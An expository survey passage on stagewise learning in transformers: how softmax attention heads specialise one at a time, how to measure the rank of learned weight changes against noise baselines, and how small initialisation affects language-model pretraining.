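When the next token depends on several earlier positions in different ways, a softmax attention layer needs several heads, so a theory of stagewise learning should predict which pattern the heads learn first and when they separate. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, by Oğuz Kaan Yüksel, Rodrigo Alvarez Lucendo and Nicolas Flammarion, examines this with a task in which some positions matter more than others. All the heads first learn the same pattern and then diverge from it one at a time, whereas in linear attention heads switch on one after another while the rest stay near zero.

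### A task with ranked groups of positions

The data are sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50. Each token depends on the twelve before it, which form three groups: the nearest four, the next four and the farthest four. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the averages of the token vectors in each group, the scores for the next token are

A₁z₁ + A₂z₂ + A₃z₃

and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Each A is a fixed 50 by 50 matrix. The matrices get weaker by a factor of 1.7 from one group to the next, so the nearest group matters most.

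One head per group is enough to solve the task. Each head spreads its attention evenly over its group's four positions, and its value-output product applies that group's matrix. A single head cannot do this for all three groups, because it applies the same matrix to everything it attends to.

Heads that mix the groups can produce the same scores as specialised heads. Suppose the scores are A₁x₁ + A₂x₂, with one position per group. One head could give the two positions weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and apply 2A₁ − A₂, while the other gives them weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and applies 2A₂ − A₁. The sum is the same, so both solutions have the same loss. Yüksel and colleagues nevertheless found that training consistently arrived at the specialised solution, so the explanation has to come from the path of training.

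### One run with three heads

The main model is a single-block transformer with three softmax heads, a feedforward layer and layer normalisation. Training used AdamW on 9,000 sequences in batches of 3,000, so each epoch takes three steps.

| Step | Passes through the data | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nearly uniform in every head |
| 60 | 20 | All three heads on the nearest group |
| 300 | 100 | Two heads on the nearest group, one on the middle group |
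| 1,000 | 333 | One head on each group |

In the first phase, which Yüksel and colleagues call competitive, all the heads converge on the same group. The cooperative phase begins when the first head leaves that group.

The attention heads could in principle change where they attend without changing the model's predictions, so Yüksel and colleagues also checked the predictions directly. They trained more transformers of the same architecture, each limited to the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens of context. During the main model's training, they measured how far its predictions were from those of each restricted model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They found that the stages of training corresponded to the 4-, 8- and 12-token models, in that order. After the first stage, the main model predicts roughly as if the chain had a memory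 of four tokens, although all twelve positions are available to it.

The same sequence of stages appeared with two blocks (though the first stage was less pronounced), with unequal weights inside a group, without weight decay, and with plain stochastic gradient descent. It also appeared, and was generally easier to see, when the farthest group was the most important, so the heads do not simply start with the nearest tokens. When the groups overlapped, learning was still incremental, but models with three and four heads learned the patterns in different orders. The theory makes no definite prediction for overlapping groups because it is unclear which positions carry the most information.

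### Changing the starting weights and the ranking

For the ablations, Yüksel and colleagues used a task with three groups of two positions and a smaller model without the feedforward layer, skip connections, layer normalisation, or key and output matrices. The model still learned in stages, so none of the missing parts is necessary for stagewise learning.

In linear attention, merging the query and key weights removed the stages because one head was then enough. The Markov-chain model also has no separate key matrix, but it still needs several heads because each group needs its own value matrix. Stages can therefore come from the need for several heads as well as from the factorisation of the query-key product.

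When all the heads started with the same weights, they stayed identical and the model learned only one pattern. Small random differences were enough to break this symmetry, but learning took longer when the starting weights were smaller. When the three groups were equally important, the number of stages fell from three to two.

### A regression model with the same stages

To explain these results, Yüksel and colleagues analysed a simpler model under gradient flow. The input is a list of T random vectors x₁, …, x_T, uncorrelated and with unit variance. Head k has a value matrix V_k and an attention pattern s_k, which consists of T weights that add up to one. The model predicts

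Σₖ V_k (s_k1 x₁ + s_k2 x₂ + … + s_kT x_T)

Each attention pattern is the softmax of T adjustable scores and does not depend on the tokens. The target has the same form plus noise, but each of its patterns puts all its weight on a single position. At the k-th most important position, the target applies the matrix m_k V_k*. The matrices V_k* have norm one and are mutually orthogonal, and the strengths m₁, m₂, … are all different.

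Because the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared error separates by position. At each position, the model in effect applies one matrix, the sum of the heads' value matrices weighted by their attention. The loss is half the total squared distance between these matrices and the target's, plus a constant from the noise. Stacked together, the matrices form a three-way table of numbers, or tensor. Each head contributes its value matrix multiplied by its list of attention weights, so training the heads is a tensor factorisation problem.

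Unrolling each d by d matrix into a column of d² numbers turns the stack into an ordinary d² by T matrix whose singular values are the strengths m₁, m₂, …. The heads then act as the hidden neurons of a two-layer linear network, like the one in the background section, except that the weights in one layer must be positive and add up to one. For strengths of 2.89, 1.7 and 1, the squared distance to the target starts at 12.24 if the value matrices are zero. It falls to 3.89 once the heads have learned the first pattern, to 1.00 after the second, and to zero after the third.

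The rank of this large matrix rises by one at each stage, but this rank is the number of attention patterns learned across the whole layer. The gradual-rank theory concerns the query-key and value-output products inside each head. Here a target matrix V_k* can have full rank, and a head can learn it all at once. Yüksel and colleagues trained only small models on synthetic data and did not measure the rank of any head's weights. Their experiments test the order and number of the patterns, and leave open whether the weights in large models gain rank gradually.

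### Why all the heads choose the same pattern first

Suppose the value matrices start at zero and attention is uniform. Gradient flow then gives every head the same initial speed:

dV_k/dt = (m₁V₁* + m₂V₂* + …)/T

This speed does not depend on the size of the head's own weights, so all the heads learn together, and none can get far ahead of the others as one can in linear attention.

The attention patterns change as the value matrices grow. At first, attention to position k rises by m_k²t²/(2T³), minus an amount that is the same for all positions. One factor of m_k comes from the value matrix, which has grown most in the strongest direction, and the other comes from the benefit of attending to position k. For the strengths above, m_k² is 8.35, 2.89 and 1, so every head's attention shifts toward the first position. Because of the factor T³, doubling the sequence length makes the initial acceleration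 eight times smaller. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) earlier analysed the escape from uniform attention for a single head.

This formula also suggests why equal importance merges two of the stages. If the strengths are equal, attention to all the relevant positions rises together instead of one group at a time. The heads could then share a broad pattern in one stage and divide it up in the next.

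The first theorem covers h heads that start exactly alike. It requires that their common value matrix is at least as well aligned with the first target matrix as with any other, and that they attend to the first position at least as much as to any other. The heads then converge to

V = (m₁/h)V₁*, with all attention on the first position

so three heads each carry a third of the first pattern. A second theorem allows small differences. If every head starts within a distance ε of the common path, the distance at time t is at most εe^(ct) for some constant c, and this guarantee lasts until the bound reaches √ε. For ε = 10⁻⁶, every head is still within 0.001 of the common path at the end of this window, whose length is proportional to log(1/ε).

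This result therefore requires the differences between heads to be small, whereas the theorem for diagonal attention requires all the attention weights to shrink to zero. The ordering condition is also easy to satisfy. If the value matrices start at zero and attention starts uniform, the condition holds only with equality, but the early growth just described immediately makes the inequalities strict.

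By the end of the competitive phase, the weights approach one of the embedded saddles described earlier, made by copying a unit and dividing its outgoing weights among the copies. They never reach it, because it lies at infinite attention scores. Zhang, Saxe and Latham did not see training approach saddles of this type in their experiments. It seems to do so with softmax attention because the heads grow together instead of one outgrowing the others. All three heads are active at the saddle, but one head could replace them, so the layer has one effective unit.

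### How a head leaves

At the shared pattern, the attention scores have almost stopped moving because of the softmax. When a head divides its attention between two positions, a given push from the loss shifts attention at a speed proportional to a²(1 − a)², where a is one position's share. Attention therefore moves about 640 times more slowly at a 99 to 1 split than at an even one. Later plateaus in this model are long because little attention remains on the other positions, even though the value matrices have reached ordinary size.

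Yüksel and colleagues consider the case where one head deviates slightly while the others all attend to the first position. If the deviating head places a small share of attention ε on the second position, its value matrix learns the second target direction at a rate of order ε, while its attention changes at a rate of only order ε³, so the values again change before the attention. But the head still attends mostly to the first position, so its new value matrix introduces an error there, which the other heads have to learn to cancel.

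For example, take three heads and the same strengths, and suppose the leaving head has moved half its attention to the second position. If its value matrix is 3.4V₂*, it contributes the required 1.7V₂* to the second position, but also an unwanted 1.7V₂* to the first. The unwanted term cancels exactly if each of the other two heads adds −0.85V₂* to its value matrix. This compensation is why the phase is called cooperative. In the small transformer, too, the remaining heads became negatively aligned with each pattern that a leaving head was learning.

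The example also shows that an attention map can keep sharpening after the corresponding drop in the loss is over. This is because any split of the leaving head's attention between the two positions can give the same predictions, as long as the value matrices compensate.

The third theorem shows that real heads stay close to this idealised arrangement for a time proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is now their initial distance from it. To go further, Yüksel and colleagues assume that the remaining heads compensate instantly. They prove only that the error in this approximation stays bounded, and otherwise rely on simulations. Within the simplified equations, the leaving head's attention moves entirely to the second position and its value matrix converges to m₂V₂*. The result requires four things:

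- The head starts at least as close to the second pattern as to any later one, in both its values and its attention.
- It gives some attention to at least one position beyond the first two.
- Its contribution already reduces the loss below the level of the first plateau.
- Its attention never returns to the first position.

The early growth of the value matrix tends to satisfy the condition on the loss. For a small deviation that starts with no bias against the second pattern, this growth takes at most (m₁/h)²/(2m₂²) units of time to do so, or 0.16 in the example, however small ε is. The theorem gives no rate for the final move of attention, which can take a long time.

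A fifth theorem extends the result to later heads. It assumes that the earlier heads have finished specialising and that the next head to specialise does not attend to the positions they already cover. The proofs therefore cover each stage separately, from a suitable starting point, and do not show that training from a random start goes through all the stages in turn.

Simulations suggest that the stages connect as the theory assumes. With three heads, 40 positions and the strengths above, the full regression equations went through the stages in order, each slower than the last. The second stage began at about t = 25 and the third at about t = 300. The simplified equations, restarted at those two times from the values the theory assumes, closely followed the full ones, including the temporary negative alignments.

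In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found the same two phases in a model whose value matrices are fixed. The model must retrieve the one token in a sequence that carries a signal. All the heads first align with the average signal, in a time that does not depend on the embedding dimension D. They separate only after a time proportional to log D. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the first phase took about 1 unit of time and the second began at about 10.

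The starting weights do not have to shrink as D grows, although the proof requires them to be below some fixed size. A random vector in D dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√D with any direction, or 0.01 in this simulation. High dimension can thus provide the small initial overlap that exponential growth needs. This matters for large transformers, whose starting weights are not especially small but whose embeddings have thousands of dimensions.

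### Fewer examples, fewer stages

The number of stages a model completes also depends on how much data it has. When Yüksel and colleagues stopped training early, before the model overfitted, models trained on fewer sequences had completed fewer stages. They interpret this as an automatic control on complexity. The model has to estimate a matrix of 2,500 numbers for each group, and a small dataset may be enough to estimate the strongest matrix but not all three.

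When data are scarce, a model that ignores distant positions can be the better choice even though it misrepresents the task. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) proved that, for stable linear sequence models, a model with too short a context can still estimate the matrices it includes, and needs fewer samples to do so. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) found a related limit in natural text, where the amount of training data restricted the context that models could use to a few tens of tokens at the largest dataset size tested.

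Dependence on dataset size is not by itself evidence of saddles. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated the effect of dataset size from that of training time. They trained small BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words, on fixed numbers of sequences from books and Wikipedia. From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and measured how often the best head's attention linked grammatically related words. This score rose sharply over a particular range of dataset sizes.

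They then calculated the minimum of the regularised training loss in the token-retrieval model for each amount of data, ignoring how training would reach it. As the data increased, the heads at this minimum picked up the features one by one, from strongest to weakest. The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that nobody has proved valid for this problem, but simulations agreed with the calculation. With little data and weak regularisation, the heads also developed different attention patterns by fitting noise, so heads that look different are not always usefully specialised.

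Strong patterns can therefore come before weak ones for a purely statistical reason. But this cannot fully explain the stages over time, because the heads in the regression equations of Yüksel and colleagues still learn the patterns one after another, even though the equations use the exact average over all possible data from the start.

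## How rank is measured, and its growth in vision transformers and GPT-2

The results so far concern diagonal entries, heads and attention patterns in small models. To test whether full attention matrices gain rank gradually, we need to measure the rank of matrices whose singular values are all above zero. Researchers use several measures, which can give very different results. The table shows five of them for a matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. The energy of a direction is its squared singular value.

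| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after dividing each by their sum | 88 |
| 90% energy rank | Fewest directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 81 |
| Participation ratio | Square of the total energy, divided by the sum of the squared energies | 3.9 |
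| Stable rank | Total energy divided by the largest energy | 2.0 |

The entropy effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value's share of their sum. Here the largest share is 10/109 and the other 99 are each 1/109, so the entropy is 4.48 and the effective rank is e^4.48, or about 88.

The first three measures mostly count directions, while the last two depend mainly on the strongest ones. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) preferred the entropy measure because it showed how far they could compress a language model. They kept only the leading directions of each weight matrix. The model's quality held up as long as they kept at least as many directions as the entropy effective rank, and it fell sharply when they kept fewer. The stable rank would not have shown this threshold, because one large singular value can hold it near 1 while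 many other directions still matter.

The theory of stages predicts that when the starting weights shrink to zero, the learned change has a few singular values of ordinary size and many close to zero, so all five measures are small. When the measures disagree, as for a matrix with a stable rank of 2 and an entropy effective rank of 88, the singular values have a long tail that the theory does not predict. A low stable rank shows that a few directions dominate, but not that there are only a few.

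The stable rank can also change even when no new component appears. It rises when a weak component catches up with the strongest one. If two singular values go from 1 and 1 to 2 and 1, the stable rank falls from 2 to 1.25, although neither component has shrunk. A curve of stable rank over time is therefore hard to interpret without the singular values.

### The rank of the weights and the rank of the learned change

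The choice of matrix matters as much as the choice of measure. A random 512 by 512 matrix whose entries have variance 1/512 has a total energy of about 512 and a largest singular value of about 2, so its stable rank is about 512/4 = 128. Suppose training then adds a rank-one change with a singular value of 10. The table gives approximate values for the starting matrix, the change and their sum.

| Measure | Start | Change | Sum |
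|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 512 | 1 | 512 |
| Entropy effective rank | 412 | 1 | 401 |
| 90% energy rank | 261 | 1 | 247 |
| Participation ratio | 256 | 1 | 33 |
| Stable rank | 128 | 1 | 6 |

The learned change has rank one by every measure, but none of them shows this when applied to the whole matrix. The counting measures stay almost the same. The stable rank falls from 128 to 6 when the learned change gains its first component, and Chen and Luo described this fall as rank collapse. The same event can therefore look like growth, collapse or almost no change, depending on the matrix and the measure.

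This helps to reconcile two findings from 2023 that seem to conflict. Yu and Wu (2023), in *Compressing Transformers*, found that the weights of trained transformers are nearly full rank. They examined DeiT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet (1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes). In each of its 12 blocks, they measured the 90% energy rank of two weight matrices: the one that computes queries, keys and values for all heads, and the first feedforward matrix. Both needed a larger share of their directions to reach 90% of their energy than the layers' outputs did.

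They also removed the smallest half of the singular values from every linear layer of the blocks, and the networks performed worse. This cut DeiT-B's parameters by a third and lowered its accuracy from 81.85% to 77.21%. Accuracy fell from 83.47% to 74.30% for Swin-B, another vision transformer, and a language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 18.7 to 29.8.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues reply that this is consistent with a low-rank change, since the starting weights need not be low-rank. In the example above, the 90% energy rank of the sum is 247, although training added a single direction. The truncation results are also consistent with a low-rank change. The rest of a network adapts to the random starting weights during training, so removing part of them can do damage even if training never changed that part.

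This consistency is not proof. Yu and Wu did not subtract DeiT-B's starting weights, so their data do not show the rank of its learned change. They also used a different measure of rank and a different matrix, which stacks the queries, keys and values of all the heads. A query-key product involves only one head, and its rank cannot exceed the head dimension.

The type of data may matter too. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* proved that inputs with low-rank embeddings allow low-rank attention matrices, and that high-rank embeddings, as in text and images, lead to attention matrices that are hard to compress. Later measurements of the weights themselves, such as those in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) and *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), do not establish the rank of the learned change, for the same reason that Yu and Wu's measurements do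 not.

A third option is to measure the rank of the update between one checkpoint and the next, as Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Perplexity*. Each update can have rank one while the total change since the start of training grows from rank one to two to three. Under stagewise learning, we would expect the rank of the total change to grow even if the rank of the individual updates did not.

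### Measurements at the usual initialization scale

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tracked the total change in the query-key and value-output products of ordinary transformers. They used full matrices, softmax attention, cross-entropy loss and the default starting weights, and they trained every layer, including the feedforward ones.

| Data | Model | Optimizer and learning rate | Passes through the data |
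|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer, 6 layers, 8 heads per layer | Adam, 0.0001 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | The same | Stochastic gradient descent, 0.3 | 500 |
| ImageNet | ViT-Base/16, 12 heads per layer | Adam, 0.003 | 360 |
| WikiText-103 | GPT-2 | Adam, 0.0003 | 3 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes. The ImageNet run took about 113,000 steps with batches of 4,096 images. GPT-2 trained on blocks of 256 tokens for 12 hours on two processors.

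In all these settings, the stable rank of the learned change rose gradually and stayed low compared with the spectrum of the starting product. In GPT-2, it remained small throughout. The growth was easiest to see on ImageNet and weakest on CIFAR-10. This could be because harder tasks require more components, but the ImageNet run also used a different model and learning rate, so the task may not explain the difference.

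The 2023 runs used no weight decay, so it cannot explain their low-rank changes. Weight decay on two factors penalises the sum of their squared entries. Andriianov and colleagues explain that, at the best factorisation, this is equivalent to penalising the sum of the product's singular values, which favours low rank. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that weight decay does lower the rank of query-key and value products in language models.

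Random matrices provide a baseline for judging whether a stable rank is low. In the CIFAR models, W_Q and W_K are 512 by 128. The product of two random matrices of this shape has a stable rank of about 41, well below its exact rank of 128, because multiplying random matrices makes the singular values more unequal.

The learned change has a different baseline. Write ΔW_Q and ΔW_K for the changes in the two factors. The change in the product is

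W_Q(0) ΔW_Kᵀ + ΔW_Q W_K(0)ᵀ + ΔW_Q ΔW_Kᵀ

and its rank can be as high as 256, twice the head dimension. If training only added small independent Gaussian noise to the two factors, the last term would be negligible. The first two terms together would behave like the product of two random 512 by 256 matrices, with a stable rank of about 58. This value would be the same after the first step as after the thousandth, since stable rank does not depend on the size of a matrix. A change that starts at a much lower stable rank and then grows is not what pure noise would produce.

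Boix-Adserà and colleagues also noted a possible connection to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only a low-rank change to its weights. In their runs, the change in weights was low-rank even without that constraint. They left open whether this explains why LoRA works.

### Smaller starting weights

The theory predicts that the pattern becomes clearer as the starting weights shrink. To test this, Boix-Adserà and colleagues retrained the 6-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-10 after multiplying the starting weights by a common factor in every layer except the one that first turns image patches into vectors. They then plotted how the spectrum of the learned change developed in a randomly chosen head of the second layer.

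A few directions dominated at every initialization scale, including the default, and the separation between them was clearer at smaller scales. After training, the stable rank of the change in the query-key product, averaged over each layer's eight heads, was lower when the starting weights were smaller. This was true in all three plotted layers (1, 3 and 5).

Part of this effect could come from simple arithmetic. If each factor's change has rank r and the starting weights are large, the first two terms of the formula above dominate and can point in different directions, which gives a rank of up to 2r. With tiny starting weights, only the last term matters, and its rank is at most r. The rank of the product's change could therefore be up to half as low with tiny starting weights, even if the factors' changes had the same rank at every scale. Measuring W_Q and W_K separately would show how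 much of the effect remains without this contribution.

Because the factor applied to nearly the whole network, we also can't determine from the sweep whether small attention weights alone are enough to produce the effect. The feedforward layers started smaller too, and they influence which gradients reach the attention heads. Still, the effect is in the direction the theory predicts, and it is the closest link in these experiments between the proof and ordinary transformers.

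### Gradual growth is not the same as steps

The theorem predicts jumps in rank separated by plateaus, but the main plots of stable rank show averages over all the heads in a layer. Suppose each of eight heads jumps from a stable rank of 1 to 2 at a different time. The average then rises in eight steps of 0.125, and if the jumps are slow, the steps merge into a smooth rise. A smooth average is therefore compatible with either stepwise or smooth growth in the individual heads. The spectra of single heads are better evidence, but there are only a few of them.

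The runs on these models support the claim that rank grows gradually. They don't test the claims about the loss and saddles, because Boix-Adserà and colleagues did not match any rise in rank to a plateau or drop in the loss, or measure whether the weights came near a saddle.

Gradual growth could also arise without saddles. The first gradient step changes W_Q by a multiple of G W_K, where G is minus the gradient with respect to the query-key product. If a few directions dominate G, the change starts with a low stable rank whatever the size of the starting weights. As the model learns, G changes, later steps add other directions, and the stable rank of the total change rises. Gradients in neural networks tend to be approximately low-rank, as Zhao and colleagues point out in *InRank*. To favour the saddle explanation over this one, an experiment would have to show that the new directions grow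 one after another, each slowly at first and then quickly.

### InRank and the feedforward layers

Zhao and colleagues studied the same question using the feedforward layers. Their theorem, covered in the background section, applies to linear networks whose starting weights line up with the directions in the data, a condition that ordinary random weights don't meet.

Even when the weights are aligned, learning happens in stages only if the modes' starting strengths are well below their targets. For example, suppose two modes have target strengths of 3 and 1, and both start at 2. Their strengths change by +1 and −1, and these changes are half complete at t = 0.15 and t = 0.20. Both components therefore appear almost together, and the learned change ends with a stable rank of 2.

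The evidence for ordinary starting weights is therefore experimental. In a two-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the singular values of the learned change in the weights grew one after another from three common types of starting weights, including Kaiming initialization, a standard random method.

In transformers, the feedforward layers showed a clear bias toward low rank, but all the singular values of the weight change in the attention layers rose above zero. This finding and the apparently conflicting one from Boix-Adserà and colleagues may both be right, because Zhao's team measured changes in individual weight matrices rather than in the products within a head. A matrix can also have a low stable rank even when many of its singular values are above zero, as in the first example in this section.

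Zhao and colleagues suggest that complicated activation functions inhibit the low-rank bias and that greater depth restores it. They observed this in two types of recurrent network, which process a sequence one element at a time. The low-rank pattern became clear when the first type went from two layers to four and the second from two to six. But the deeper networks generalised worse. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch returned the four-layer network to normal performance, but the pattern then became unclear again. So a low-rank change is not always a sign of good learning, and it can depend on ordinary training settings.

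They then turned the observation into a training method, also called InRank. It freezes the starting weights W₀ and writes each feedforward matrix as W₀ + UV, where U and V begin with a rank of 2. During training, the method adds columns to U and rows to V if the variance of the weaker singular values of UV exceeds 10% of the variance of all its singular values.

In an efficient version, the rank grows only during the first of 100 passes through WikiText-103. The method then replaces the whole matrix, including W₀, with a product of two factors that has the rank reached by then, and trains the factors. The table compares this version with ordinary training and with models that had the same rank from the start.

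| GPT-2 model | Full rank | Average rank with InRank | Perplexity, full rank | Perplexity, InRank | Perplexity, fixed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124 million parameters) | 768 | 254 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| Medium (354 million) | 1,024 | 286 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| Large (774 million) | 1,280 | 312 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.8 |

A quarter to a third of the full rank was enough to match ordinary training, and the medium model trained in 37% less time. The larger full-rank models did worse than the small one, probably because they overfitted during 100 passes through the same text. If so, limiting rank may have helped the larger models partly by reducing overfitting.

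These results show that a low-rank feedforward layer is sufficient for this task, but not that unconstrained training would have produced one, because the method determines when the rank grows. Growing the rank improved perplexity by only 0.1 to 0.4 compared with fixing it from the start, so most of the benefit came from having a suitable rank rather than from reaching it gradually.

The rule for adding rank can also miss weaker directions, because it depends on the variance of the weaker singular values, which is zero when they are all equal. For the matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, the rule would add nothing beyond rank 2, even though the entropy effective rank is 88. The ranks in the table are therefore more like stable rank than a count of directions.

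### Comparing each measure with noise

A rank measure means little without a reference value. Altaf (2026) argues in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that researchers should report every such number next to the same measure on a random matrix of the same shape. For an m by n Gaussian matrix, the stable rank is close to

mn / (√m + √n)²

which gives 128 for the 512 by 512 matrix above. Shape matters: the baseline is a quarter of the maximum rank for a square matrix, but about 53% for a 128 by 896 one.

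Altaf fine-tuned two small, already trained language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words in random order. The optimizer settings and the number of training tokens were the same for each. For the noise baseline, he subtracted one random initialization of the same model from another. The table gives the results for Qwen as a percentage of the maximum rank, averaged over all attention and feedforward matrices.

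| Measure | Change from instruction tuning | Noise | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3 | 99.6 | 97.6 |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6 | 92.8 | 84.6 |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Participation ratio | 38.1 | 75.4 | 53.7 |
| Stable rank | 9.7 | 43.6 | 17.8 |

The change looks almost like noise when measured by the threshold count, but it is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise when measured by the stable rank. Its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise, and a long tail of weaker directions holds most of the rest. The same pattern appeared in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters, where the stable rank of the difference was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise.

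The changes to the attention matrices also had a lower stable rank than noise, but the gap varied between matrices. In Qwen, the stable rank of the change from instruction tuning was about 8 times lower than that of noise for the query and key matrices, 4 times lower for the output matrix and only 2 times lower for the value matrix. In SmolLM2, the output matrix had the largest gap, a factor of about 25. Each of these matrices contains all the heads, so the figures cannot be compared directly with those for the products that Boix-Adserà and colleagues measured.

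This baseline changes how several earlier claims can be interpreted. Studies that counted directions described fine-tuning updates as high-rank or nearly full-rank. Altaf agrees with the counts but shows that they don't reflect how concentrated the updates are. In 2025, Taiqiang Wu and colleagues found that the entropy effective rank of the weights hardly changes when a language model learns to follow instructions, and took this as a sign that such training is superficial.

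Altaf tested that inference on Qwen3-0.6B by adding random noise of the same size as the real update. The noise changed the effective rank by only 0.5%, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 59.5% to about 4%. The real update changed the effective rank by 0.13% and produced a working assistant. Effective rank barely changes when the weights change by this amount, for the same reason that it fell only from 412 to 401 in the 512 by 512 example.

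A low stable rank does not show that a model has learned anything complex, and on its own it is not evidence of learning in stages. In both models, the most concentrated update came from training on text with scrambled words, which teaches little beyond word frequencies. Its stable rank was 4.2% of the maximum in Qwen and 0.9% in SmolLM2. The difference between two checkpoints that turned out to have separate random starts also had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than that of noise.

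For the vision transformers and GPT-2, Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared the learned change in the product of attention weight matrices with the product's random starting value. This gives a rough noise baseline for the final rank, but the growth in rank needs a further check because noise can build up during training.

Suppose the change in a 512 by 512 matrix has one learned component with singular value 10, and random noise from the training batches gradually accumulates until its squared singular values sum to 100, the square of the learned component's. The stable rank then rises smoothly from 1 to 2, even though the model has learned no second component and no noise direction has a singular value above about 0.9.

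Altaf counts the singular values that are larger than the largest one in a random matrix of the same size, and this count could settle the question. In the example, it stays at 1 while the stable rank doubles. In the released models, it averaged between 22 and 243 per matrix, so those updates contain many directions that noise alone would not produce. Repeating the count at successive checkpoints would show whether training adds such directions gradually, and plotting them for each head would show whether they appear one at a time.

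Altaf measured each fine-tuning run only at its end, so the runs give only weak evidence about how rank grows. When he trained on 2.5 to 2.7 times as much code, the stable rank of the weight change rose from 9.4% to 11.4% of the maximum in Qwen and from 3.4% to 4.2% in SmolLM2. The change was less concentrated after longer training, as gradual rank growth would predict, but two measurements per model are too few to show whether the rank rose in stages, rose steadily, or rose because noise accumulated.

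## Rank during language-model pretraining

Language-model training runs save many checkpoints, so researchers can check directly whether rank grows during pretraining. Most studies have tracked the whole weight matrices instead of the learned change, so their curves are hard to compare with the theory. This problem is smaller when the starting weights are small, because the learned change soon becomes larger than they are. A June 2026 study compared small and ordinary starting weights in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

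### Small and standard starting weights

In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Liangkai Hang, Junjie Yao and colleagues drew each starting weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = d^(−γ)

where d is the number of inputs to the matrix. The usual scale is γ = 0.5, and a larger γ gives smaller weights. With 2,048 inputs, σ is 0.022 at γ = 0.5 and 0.00049 at γ = 1, which is 45 times smaller.

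Jacot and colleagues used a similar exponent for deep linear networks, but applied it to the variance, so their values are twice as large. Their boundary between starting near a solution and starting near a saddle corresponds to γ = 0.5 here, and γ = 1 is well on the saddle side. The boundary may be elsewhere in transformers, which have skip connections and normalization.

Hang and colleagues used AdamW to train models with 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, code and mathematics. The smaller initialization lowered the validation loss at every size, but the gain shrank from about 0.05 in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. They traced the shrinking gain to two parts of the architecture.

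The first is the small constant ε in the normalization layers. Before each attention or feedforward layer, RMSNorm divides a token's vector by √(m + ε), where m is the mean of its squared entries and ε prevents division by zero. At γ = 1 and width 2,048, m starts at about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, far below the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵, so the normalized vector is only 15% of its intended size. In the smallest model (width 768), it is 38%, so the problem gets worse as models get wider. At γ = 0.5 and width 2,048, the error is only 1%.

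The second is the attention sink, the tendency of language models to put a large share of their attention on the first token. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, this share was about 0.11 higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.5. Hang and colleagues added gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A head can then reduce its output without having to attend to an uninformative token.

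| Change to the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Reduction in loss, γ = 0.5 | Reduction in loss, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Then add gated attention | 0.004 | 0.047 |

From these figures, the advantage of the small start appears to have grown from 0.003 to about 0.08. Gating also added about 150 million parameters, but the same addition hardly helped at γ = 0.5, so extra capacity alone does not explain the gain. The researchers estimate that the small start helped as much as making the model 79% larger.

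The same pattern appeared in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models had about 1.5 and 3 billion parameters in total and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The gain faded at the larger size, but the two changes restored it.

The next table gives benchmark scores for the modified 1.5-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | Gain |
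|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (science questions) | 27.28 | 29.01 | 1.73 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 8.80 | 13.00 | 4.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.32 | 27.11 | 1.79 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 38.74 | 43.38 | 4.64 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 28.18 | 29.50 | 1.32 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 40.17 | 40.22 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 2.70 | 7.60 | 4.90 |
| MATH500 (competition math) | 6.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 |
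| Average | 22.15 | 24.98 | 2.83 |

(The paper reports an average of 22.47 for γ = 0.5 and a gain of 2.51, but these figures do not match its rows.) Guessing would score about 25 on MMLU, so both models' scores reflect little knowledge of its content. The math gains are large relative to the starting scores, but both models still fail at least 90% of the problems.

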